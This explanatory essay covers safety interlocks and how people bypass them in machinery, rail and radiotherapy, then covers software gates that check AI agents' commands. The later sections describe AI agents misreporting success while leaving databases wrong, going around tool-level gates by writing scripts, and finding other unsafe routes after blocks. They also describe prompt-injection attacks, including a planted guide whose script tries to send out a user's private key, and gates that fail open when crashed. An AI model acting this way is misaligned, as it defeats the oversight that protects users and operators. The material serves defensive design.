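Workers mostly defeat a guard because it interferes with a particular task. In the newer survey, 63.3 percent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which workers most often defeat guards, 52.1 percent named setup and 51.1 percent named repair. In all three, the worker often needs to watch moving parts up close, but a closed guard may hide the parts and opening it stops them.

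In the 2006 study, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose guards workers had defeated for setup or automatic running had no safe way to do that work with the guard active. Fifty-eight percent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so age was not the main problem. About half carried a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets European rules, although the press release gives the share as a "great majority".

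In 2004, when people gave their own explanations for defeating safeguards, 43 percent of the reasons concerned saving time, pressure to work faster, or higher output. Other reasons included convenience and awkward machines. People seem more inclined to defeat guards with doors than light barriers, probably because a light barrier does not block the view or need opening.

In 69 percent of cases, workers who had defeated a device for a special task left it defeated for automatic running, even though they could usually have restored it quickly. About 5 percent of operators did not know that their machine had a defeated device. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger from the defeat at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers attribute the operators' lower rating to their using the machine every day, usually without anything happening.

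In the newer survey, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 33 percent of machines in companies where managers tolerated it, and on 22.9 percent where they did not. An accident caused by a defeat had occurred in 36.8 percent of the companies with tolerant managers and 17.9 percent of the others. Tolerance probably causes some of this difference, but company size may explain part of it, because small companies had both more tolerant managers and more defeated machines. Reporting may also play a part, since respondents who know of many defeats are more likely to know of one that a manager accepted.

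### Scoring the incentive to defeat

An inspector can find defeated devices only after someone has defeated them. The German insurers' research institute therefore developed a way to predict where it will happen, and ISO 14119, the standard for guard interlocks, now includes it. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) sets out the method. For each protective device, someone who knows the machine lists every task, including setup, cleaning and fault clearing, and answers three questions about each:

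1. Does the machine's current operating mode permit this task?
2. Can the worker do the task without defeating the device?
3. What would the worker gain if the device were not there?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the incentive is high and the assessor can stop there. Otherwise, the assessor answers the third question by scoring several possible gains, such as faster work or a better view, as 0 for no advantage, + for a slight one or ++ for a clear one. The incentive is "present" if any gain scores at least one plus, and low if they all score 0.

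The device's overall result must be that of its worst task, not an average across tasks, because workers were found to often leave a defeat in place. If 19 tasks give no incentive to defeat the guard and one task requires it, an average would look reassuring, but that one task could leave the guard out of action for the other 19 as well.

Suppose a packaging machine folds cartons behind an interlocked gate. Cartons keep catching on the belt, and the worker can only see where while the belt is moving. Opening the gate stops the belt, so the worker cannot find the fault with the guard active.

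The designer can add a mode for working with the gate open. *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019) requires this mode to turn off automatic control, reduce speed or power if possible, and make the worker hold an enabling device while moving the machine in short steps or with an electronic handwheel. An enabling device is a switch that stops the movement when the worker lets go.

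| Question about clearing the jam | Gate stops all movement | With a slow-speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operating mode permit the task? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the worker do it without defeating the gate's interlock? | No | Yes |
| Gain in speed from defeating it | Not scored | 0 |
| Gain in visibility from defeating it | Not scored | 0 |
| Incentive | High | Low |

If the belt runs at its normal 500 millimetres per second and the machine takes half a second to stop after the worker reacts, a trapped hand travels 25 centimetres. At 10 millimetres per second, it travels half a centimetre. The slower speed lets the worker see what they would have seen by defeating the gate, at much lower risk.

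The scores in the right-hand column assume that the slow mode is quick to select and shows the fault well. If the worker had to fetch a key from an office, defeating the gate would save time and the incentive would be scored as "present". The method cannot predict whether anyone would act on the incentive, because that also depends on the people and the company. It also misses any task the assessor leaves off the list. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) therefore recommends involving the machine's future operators, and warns that designers must make it hard to misuse a special mode for regular production.

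A high result means that the machine does not meet European safety requirements, whatever its other scores. The manufacturer can then redesign it before sale, which is better than relying on coded switches to stop workers from defeating a guard that gets in the way of their job. KANBrief still recommends coded switches as a second measure and automatic detection as a third. For instance, if a machine's records show ten cleared jams in a shift but no gate openings, someone has probably defeated the interlock.

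### How much protection a bypass removes

Even a short authorised bypass can matter a great deal if the check is otherwise reliable. Engineers describe a check's reliability by its average unavailability, U, which is the fraction of the time that it would fail to act if needed. If the check can fail without anyone noticing, and T hours pass between tests, then:

U ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour. The chance that the check has failed is zero just after a successful test. It then grows by about λ every hour, to about λT just before the next test, so the average is about λT/2.

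If a check has a failure rate of one in a million per hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the fraction of time it is unavailable, U, is about 0.0044, or 38 hours a year. If operators also bypass the check for 40 hours a year, this adds 40/8,760, or 0.0046, roughly doubling the total to 0.0090. If the plant needs the check once every ten years on average, it would then fail when needed about once in 1,100 years instead of once in 2,300.

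The calculation assumes a single check with a constant failure rate and a small λT. It also assumes that each test finds every dangerous fault, that repairs are immediate and complete, and that nothing else protects the plant during the bypass. The most doubtful assumption is that the danger is equally likely at any time. Operators often bypass checks during startup and maintenance, when the danger is more likely. If it were ten times as likely during those 40 hours, the bypass would account for about ten times as many protection failures as the hidden faults.

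Testing can require a bypass, so more frequent tests don't always help. The table assumes each test takes the check out of service for four hours.

| Time between tests | Hours a year lost to hidden faults | Hours a year lost to testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 38.4 | 4 | 42.4 |
| Four months | 12.8 | 12 | 24.8 |
| One month | 3.2 | 48 | 51.2 |

Monthly testing is worse than annual testing here, and the best interval is about four months. A designer could do better than any of these intervals by installing two sensors, so that one stays in service while a technician tests the other.

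If a factory's workers have permanently defeated one interlock in ten, the average unavailability across all its interlocks is at least 0.1, more than 20 times the figure for hidden faults with annual testing. More reliable switches would reduce that average only slightly.

### Managing a bypass in a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries often run continuously for years, so technicians have to test and repair some safety equipment while the plant is running. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries, allows bypasses but requires controls on them.

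Suppose a sensor closes a tank's inlet valve when the liquid rises too high, and a technician needs to bypass the sensor to repair it while the tank is filling. A supervisor or engineer who knows what the sensor protects against should authorise the bypass, so that the technician doesn't decide alone. The bypass switch should require a key or password to keep others from using it.

IEC 61511 allows operation to continue during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. In this case, a worker could watch an independent level gauge and close the valve by hand. If the level rises by 10 millimetres a minute and 300 millimetres remain above the point where the sensor would have acted, the worker has 30 minutes to respond. If the tank fills ten times faster, the worker has only three minutes, which may be too short, and stopping the filling would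 be safer. A substitute that works nine times in ten would cut the 40-hour bypass's contribution from 0.0046 to about 0.0005.

The authorisation should also have a time limit, based on how long the substitute can be relied on. A worker can watch a gauge for an hour but probably not for a week. When the limit expires, the supervisor should either approve the bypass again for a stated reason or stop the operation. Without a limit, a two-hour bypass can become permanent because a spare part is late, without anyone deciding that it should.

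Operators need to know about the bypass for as long as it is in place, including those who come on shift after it began. The standard calls for an alarm, a procedure or both to alert them. Repeating the alarm at each shift change would alert the new crew while adding few extra alarms.

To restore the interlock, someone should turn the switch back and then test that a high level closes the inlet, because the technician might have connected the new sensor wrongly or left a valve closed. The entry in the bypass log should stay open until that test succeeds.

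### The isolated warning system at Southall

On September 19, 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people. The driver had missed two caution signals before the red one.

The train had an Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a caution or stop signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Staff had isolated it in the leading cab because of a fault, and the operator, Great Western Trains, kept the train in service at full speed. A second system that could have stopped the train automatically was on board but switched off.

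John Uff's public inquiry blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised the company's maintenance and the lack of rules to prevent normal running with the warning system isolated. The driver would probably have braked at the first caution signal if the horn had been working. He knew that the system was off, so a clearer indicator in the cab would not have been enough. The train needed substitute protection, such as a second person watching the signals or a much lower speed, and a firm point at which it had to leave service.

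### What a good override needs

An override should allow one action and then end. A bypass opened for one job can stay open for every later job, as the German study found. The button under the hood of the 1974 cars avoided this because it allowed only one start. Users of AI agents can make the factory workers' mistake if they approve one command by setting a rule that allows all similar ones.

The permission should also expire if nobody uses it. Suppose a supervisor allows an operator to open a blocked valve, but a phone call delays the operator for two hours. By then the pressure may have changed, and the supervisor's decision may no longer be sound. How long the permission should last depends on how quickly conditions change. It could be seconds for an aircraft and a day for a building project.

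Requiring operators to record a reason for each override makes them pause, and the records later help the designer improve the check. If operators override the same check 30 times in a month and give the same reason 28 times, the check is probably producing false blocks and needs a better rule. The form should be short, because people in a hurry will type anything to get past a long one.

A second person can catch a mistake if they look at the situation for themselves. This takes time, so it suits a prescription or a planned repair better than an emergency such as a fire. Many hospitals let clinicians open a restricted patient record immediately in an emergency and have someone review the access afterwards. The review cannot prevent the first misuse, but staff who expect to be reviewed are less likely to misuse the access routinely.

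Everyone an override puts at risk should be able to see that it is active, including people who don't use the controls. WA FACE's *Safety Interlocks Bypassed on Feller Bunchers* (2019) describes tree-cutting machines whose hydraulics should stop when the cab door opens. It calls bypassing this interlock a common practice and warns that a new operator or mechanic may not know about it. A light on the operator's screen would not help a mechanic standing beside the cutting head, so the warning has to be visible from there too.

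### Whether some checks should have no override

Some safety specialists think nobody should ever disable certain checks. Otto's checklist for the German insurers states that disabling a protective device "is not permitted even in exceptional cases". In the newer survey, 81.4 percent of respondents said defeating safeguards was never tolerable, and 12.2 percent would accept it in exceptional circumstances. Those answers concern defeats, however, not designed overrides, which are much easier to control.

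The strongest reason to leave out an override is that the person who would use it is likely to be wrong. Someone who has misunderstood the situation is often sure that the check is faulty. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. People who are late or tired are also tempted to use an override, and each time nothing goes wrong, the next use becomes easier.

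The objection is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. The pilots at Warsaw had no way to release the spoilers and reversers when the computers failed to register the landing. Rescuers may have to move a machine with its guard open to free someone trapped inside. Some warships have a "battle short" switch that overrides equipment protection in combat, because losing power during an attack could be worse than damaging a generator.

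The disagreement depends on how often an override would save a life and how often its misuse would kill someone. Suppose an override on a given machine would save a life once in 10,000 years, while people misuse it once in ten years and one misuse in 500 kills someone. Misuse then causes a death once in 5,000 years, so the override causes two deaths for each life it saves. If a time limit and a second person prevent three-quarters of the misuse, it causes a death only once in 20,000 years, and the override saves two lives for each death it causes. Nobody knows how often an override would save a life in emergencies that the designer did not foresee, so the calculation can't settle a real case.

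The designer can, however, ask whether it is safe for the system to stay blocked. A microwave oven can stay off indefinitely, and nobody needs to run it with the door open, so its door interlock should have no override. A gust lock's throttle stops should have none either while the aircraft is on the ground, because the aircraft can safely stay there. An aircraft in flight or a patient who needs a drug cannot wait indefinitely, and an absolute block in those cases relies on the designer having foreseen every situation.

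A technician with tools and enough time can usually dismantle even a block that has no override. Relying on this may be acceptable for a factory machine that can safely stand idle for a day. If people need to get past the block within minutes, the designer should provide an override and test it under realistic conditions, because people will otherwise improvise a bypass that has no time limit and leaves no record.

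## Software checks that every command must pass

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, left several interlocks out of the design and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses. Some of the patients died.

### The Therac-25

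The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because equipment in the beam's path absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so the main danger was firing the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits against this. AECL, the Canadian manufacturer, decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25, since its computer could check the machine's condition. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion without giving a reason.

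The software stopped treatment when it detected a fault, but it often displayed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers. If the software classed the fault as minor, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Stops were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

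In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine stopped again with the same message. This repeated until the machine would not let the operator continue. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. Because operators could resume treatment with one key, the software's block had become a warning, and they had learned to dismiss it.

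Investigators know most about two accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Both came from the same software fault:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and filled in the rest of the form.
2. The software began to set the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen.
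4. The software looked for such edits only while a certain flag was set. It cleared the flag after the first magnet instead of the last, so it missed the change.
5. Another part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned on a beam of X-ray strength with no filter in its way.

The machine then stopped with "Malfunction 54". The intense beam had overwhelmed its detectors, so it showed a dose far below the prescribed one. In the first accident, the operator pressed P, and the beam came on again as the patient was trying to get up. That patient died five months later, and the second patient died within three weeks.

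The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. He had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it, which helps explain why earlier testing had not found it.

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then found the same bug in his Therac-20. For years, fuses and breakers on that machine had tripped up to three times a week whenever new students used it, because the students edited the form in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off. This rare comparison of the same fault in two machines, one with independent protection and one without, is strong evidence for keeping the hardware.

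Correcting individual faults was not enough to prevent further overdoses. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair made the system at least 100,000 times safer. Canadian regulators wanted every dose-rate malfunction to end the treatment, but AECL only cut the number of retries from five to three. In January 1987, a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington.

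The FDA decided that it could not rely on software alone and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit works whichever bug caused the pulse, even one nobody has found. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should treat all of a machine's software as a single component and never make it solely responsible for safety.

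Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, returned to the subject 30 years later. Where designers still used hardware backups, Leveson wrote, software often controlled them.

But an independent second device will also fail if it is built to the same wrong requirement as the first, as extra sensors would have at Warsaw. According to Leveson and Turner, in most computer-related accidents the programmers had correctly coded requirements that were wrong.

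### Where the check has to sit

Software can make a good check if it is separate from the program it controls. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three conditions for one in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, and Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, apply them to AI agents:

- The system must invoke the monitor every time.
- The programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it.
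- It must be small enough for people to verify.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the first condition, complete mediation, a general design principle in 1975. The Therac-25's checks met none of the three conditions well. The checks shared memory with the code that set up the beam, and AECL had written very little documentation that a reviewer could have compared them against.

For an AI agent, the place of the check matters more than its wording. Take a company that wants its agent never to delete a customer record less than seven years old. It could put that rule in several places:

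| Place of the rule | What enforces it | How a deletion could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's written instructions | Nothing | The agent overlooks the rule, or follows an attacker's text instead. |
| The agent's "delete record" tool | The tool's code | The agent writes a script that connects to the database directly. |
| A gate that alone holds the database password | The gate's code | Someone changes the gate or leaks the password. |

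Writing a rule into an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The rule is still worth including, because an agent that usually complies will have fewer commands blocked. A gate is a software check that allows, blocks or holds a proposed command. It can enforce the rule only if every command must pass through it to reach the database.

Many gates for agents sit in the program that passes tool calls along. They can check the calls that the agent declares, but not what a script does after the agent starts it. Hempel and colleagues therefore run the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer connected to the outside only through a few channels for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. A deletion has to cross one of these channels whether it comes from a tool or a script.

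But commands are harder to interpret at the edge of the virtual machine, where a gate receives a web request to a certain address. A gate at the tool receives "cancel this booking" and the booking's number, which makes it easier to write an exact rule. A company can use both, with narrow rules at the tool and a broad restriction at the edge.

A simple way to check for a path around the gate is to shut the gate down, give the agent a harmless test record and ask it to delete the record by any means. If the record is deleted, the agent can bypass the gate.

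Anderson's third condition, a monitor that people can verify, has become more practical to meet. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, wrote the core of a gate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. They proved that the core applies its rules as written. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates the rules and carries calls to the core, and they cannot establish that the rules are right.

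### Changes between the check and the action

A check establishes only the state of the system at the time it runs. The Tyler accidents happened because an operator changed the form after the software had read it. Programmers call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

An AI agent may turn a request into a plan, and the plan into a command, some time after a person approved the request, which leaves many opportunities for something to change before the command runs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the agent may alter the command, the facts behind the approval may go out of date, or someone may replace the policy. It proposes tying the permission to the exact final command, checking the conditions again when the permission is used, and letting it be used only once. Approval to pay $500 to one supplier then cannot cover $5,000,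 another account or a second payment.

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested a small version of the design by making 32 attempts to use one permission at the same moment. In each of 100 trials, exactly one attempt succeeded. The test ran in the memory of a single program, so it shows that the design can work but not how it would perform in a bank's network.

Simultaneous commands can together exceed a limit that depends on a running total. If an account has a daily limit of $1,000 and an agent proposes two transfers of $600 at once, the gate may read a total of zero for both and allow both, for $1,200 in all. To prevent this, the gate has to read the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step. The Therac-25's software instead tested and set shared variables in separate operations, so another task could act in between.

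The gate also needs a rule for failed transfers. Agenra subtracts each attempt from the agent's allowance before the tool runs and never restores it. If a transfer times out, nobody may know whether the money left, so restoring the allowance could let the agent pay twice. This rule occasionally wrongly blocks a retry, when the transfer did fail but the retry no longer fits under the limit. Agenra's proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, so an application with several agents would have to ensure that they do.

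### When the gate itself fails

A software gate can crash, lose its connection to the database or take too long to respond. If it fails open, the command goes through unchecked. This is especially risky when an attacker may be steering the agent, because the attacker can then bypass the gate with any input that crashes it. Unusual commands are also more likely than routine ones to crash a program, and they may well be more dangerous.

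If the gate fails closed, one fault can stop all the agent's work, and a team that loses a day to it will be tempted to remove the gate. Wu and colleagues' system fails closed for payments and similar actions, refusing them if any required evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. For most agents, it makes sense to decide whether to fail closed based on the action. A flight search can go ahead without the gate, while a refund can wait until someone has repaired the gate.

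The software that checks commands should alert a person when it fails, just as a cockpit should show when its takeoff warning has lost power.

### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate that never fails cannot enforce every rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce if it has correct information and can only allow or block actions. To enforce a rule, the gate must never let a forbidden sequence of actions through and never interfere with a permitted one. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked everything would meet the definition.

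Ray concludes that a software gate that checks commands can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up at a definite step. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that monitors watching a running program can enforce only safety properties. Ray extends this result to gates that act before an irreversible command and have to handle data such as names and amounts. The gate must also be able to remember enough to recognise which sequences of commands are still permitted.

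A daily cap on transfers meets both conditions. With a cap of $1,000 per recipient, the gate has to remember one total for each recipient and day:

| Proposed transfer to one recipient | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | Allow | $400 |
| $350 | $750 | Allow | $750 |
| $300 | $1,050 | Block | $750 |
| $250 | $1,000 | Allow | $1,000 |
| $1 | $1,001 | Block | $1,000 |

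The gate blocks only a transfer that would take the day's total to one recipient above $1,000, since a violation can occur only at that transfer. It needs a clock that the agent cannot change, or the agent could reset the total by starting a new day. The gate enforces only the rule as written, so an agent could send $20,000 to 20 recipients without breaking the cap. A company worried about that would need a second cap on the total sent to all recipients.

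The rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is different because the gate can never detect a violation. After a payment, the agent may still send the confirmation in a minute or next week. Blocking the payment would be wrong if the agent was going to confirm it, but once the gate allows the payment, it cannot make the agent send the confirmation.

A deadline does not solve this. If the agent must confirm a payment by midnight and fails to, the violation occurs at midnight, but there is no command for the gate to block. A designer can choose a weaker rule that the gate can enforce, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The agent could still leave one payment unconfirmed forever, but it could not have two unconfirmed at once.

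Ray's result also assumes that the gate has the relevant facts. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers is a safety property, since each violation is a particular email, but enforcing it requires judging whether the text contains personal data. If a classifier or a person makes that judgement, the gate will miss some violations and block some permitted emails, even if it applies the rule perfectly.

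Rules that depend on earlier actions can also surprise the people who revise them. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, with a gate that searches its permissions in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the gate uses up the widened permission and leaves only the one for A. Although the revision only loosened a permission, it now blocks the legitimate deletion of B and allows a forbidden second deletion of A.

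### Holding an action for a later decision

Some commands can be judged harmless or dangerous only from what follows them. Kairos, the system Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore lets the gate hold a command and decide later, as well as release or refuse it immediately.

In one example, an agent is setting up a software project from a guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Refusing all such scripts would break many legitimate projects, but allowing this one could leave malicious code in the user's files. Kairos writes the script to a copy of the folder that only the agent can see. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, but a fixed rule blocks the attempt. A second decision-maker called the oracle, which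 can be a language model or a person, now has evidence of what the script does and discards the script.

Kairos can hold some commands while the agent keeps working. File changes are easy to hold because the agent can continue with the copy. If a web request returns only a success message, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs information from the reply, the oracle has to decide before Kairos sends the request.

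Holding also makes more rules enforceable. For the rule about payments, the gate can hold each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then send both in order. This works only if the agent can write the confirmation before the money moves. If the confirmation must include the bank's receipt number, the agent can't write it until the payment goes through, but the gate holds the payment until it receives the confirmation, so neither is ever sent.

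Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0 percent without a defence to 2.7 percent with Kairos. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1 percent of its tasks, about as many as without Kairos. A strict version of Kairos, which refused everything its fixed rules could not approve, was no better at stopping attacks and reduced task completion to 42.7 percent.

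The strict version had neither holding nor the oracle, so this comparison does not show how much each contributes. An oracle that decided every case immediately might also have recovered many of the lost tasks. The tools in AgentDojo are simulated, so an adapter had to stand in for the edge of the virtual machine. Each configuration ran only once.

Holding commands makes longer tasks harder to complete, because the agent builds on results that may never take effect. Kairos can discard a file but cannot erase the agent's memory of writing it, so it has to notify the agent of each refusal. In a test with open-ended tasks and attacks, the agent completed 37.1 percent of users' tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent with no defense. Most of the loss came from tasks that had to continue past several held commands.

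If a call to the oracle fails or its answer makes no sense, Kairos blocks the command. The oracle can approve only commands that the fixed rules left undecided. An attacker can still fool it, particularly when a user has told the agent to follow a document's instructions and the attacker has written some of them. When an attacker kept rewriting the hidden instructions, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

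### Gates in an airline-booking test

Most tests of gates measure how many attacks they stop. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether simple gates could help an agent do its job when nobody is attacking it. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a public test in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer. The agent has a written policy on matters such as refunds, but the airline's tools do not enforce it. The cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it.

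The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. In 78 percent of its failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. The agent could report success, and an operator reading the log would have seen nothing unusual.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, each a short program that checks the proposed command against the database and one policy rule. A gate that blocks a command returns the reason to the agent. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. In a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The share of tasks that the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8 to 26 percent.

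The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

To find out how often the gates were right, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked command with the benchmark's correct solution. They pooled the blocks from several runs:

| Gate | What it should block | Blocks | Correct blocks |
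|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the policy protects | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Only 5 percent of the baggage gate's blocks were correct, so it mostly stopped the agent from doing what the customer needed. Someone who saw only the overall gain would have kept the gate. Fixed rules give consistent answers, but a wrong rule will repeat its error whenever the same situation comes up.

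Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the 12-point improvement. When they removed each of the five gates in turn, this was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The drop was about 2 points, which is surprisingly small if the gate produced nearly all of the gain. All 161 of its blocks were correct, which is better evidence that it was useful.

In one task, the customer lies to the agent to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate relies on the booking record, not the customer's claims. Instructions about the policy would not have helped much, because the agent was wrong about the facts rather than the rule.

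A correct block did not always lead the agent to complete the task. In another case, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution and failed all five times. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation that accompanies each block, since the experiment did not test gates that block without explaining why. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the same policy they tested them on, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

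The gates fail open, meaning that if one crashes, the test program records the error and lets the command through. This keeps bugs in the gates from adding false blocks, and it is reasonable in an experiment, where no real passenger loses a booking. An airline should instead block cancellations when a gate crashes, because a short delay while someone repairs the gate does less harm than cancelling a trip by mistake.

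The retail part of τ²-bench served as a control, because its tools already reject most forbidden changes. Gates had no silent errors to prevent there, and the success rate with gates fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent over 64 attempts, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the fall came from a bug that made one gate block corrected commands. A company that can change its own tools should therefore put the rule in the tools, and keep separate gates for tools it cannot change.

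Reddy and colleagues also tried the airline gates with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from late 2025. With the gates, its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. However, they ran only five attempts per task and did not repeat the experiment, and the statistical range for the gain starts just above zero. Even with this model, the gates blocked forbidden changes in 43 of 250 attempts. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

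Another experiment on the same family of tests had much less encouraging results. Checks blocked 94 percent of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent still completed fewer than 5 percent of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe ways to continue. This is a single study, described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies that gives most of the field's main findings its lowest rating for certainty.

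The two experiments used different checks and measures, so their results do not contradict each other. Ray's analysis helps to explain why such results are hard to predict. Once a block changes what an agent proposes next, recordings of the agent working without a gate may be of little use in predicting how it will behave with one. Anyone who adds a gate therefore has to run the agent with the gate in place, and count the tasks the agent completes properly as well as the commands the gate blocks.

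## Automatic intervention in vehicles, aircraft and robots

A safety check on a moving machine has to replace an unsafe command with a safe action, such as full braking, while there is still room for that action to work. If the check only refuses a car's command to accelerate towards a wall, the car keeps rolling towards it. Refusing the command is enough when a software gate blocks a deletion, because the file then stays as it was.

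The safe action depends on the machine. A car can usually stop, and a drone at the edge of one of DJI's old no-fly zones could hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't do either in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests a safe circle for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

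Engineers often want to use a controller that is too complex to verify. The Simplex design pairs it with a simple, trusted controller and a monitor that switches between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that has been proven correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then confirms that they are in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

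A vehicle's monitor often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct. It only has to find out whether the machine could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine will be, and how fast it will be moving, a fraction of a second after carrying out the command.
3. It calculates whether the simple controller could bring the machine to safety from there.
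4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor allows only commands that lead to another such state. When it blocks a command, the simple controller can still recover from the current state. The machine therefore stays safe however bad the complex controller is, provided the sensors and the monitor's predictions are accurate.

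The monitor must check whether the machine can still recover, because a collision can become unavoidable before the machine hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that airlines had used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

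Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, and that the simple controller must run on time. The Therac-25's checks had no such protection from the rest of its software.

The designer also has to decide when the backup should return control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the machine is safe, the complex controller may immediately repeat the unsafe command, and control will flip back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues call the alternative a latched design, in which the backup stays in control until the machine meets a separate condition for release.

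A car can avoid every collision and still be unable to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also considers whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

### When the brakes have to come on

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor's rule follows from the stopping distance:

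d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 4.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 18.75 metres while braking. The monitor must act before the gap falls below 23.25 metres.

Errors in what the monitor measures or assumes increase the gap it needs:

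| Condition | Gap needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| All measurements exact | 23.25 |
| The distance sensor reads 1 metre too long | 24.25 |
| The car is really moving at 15.5 m/s | 24.67 |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 24.75 |
| A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 32.63 |
| All four together | 37.23 |

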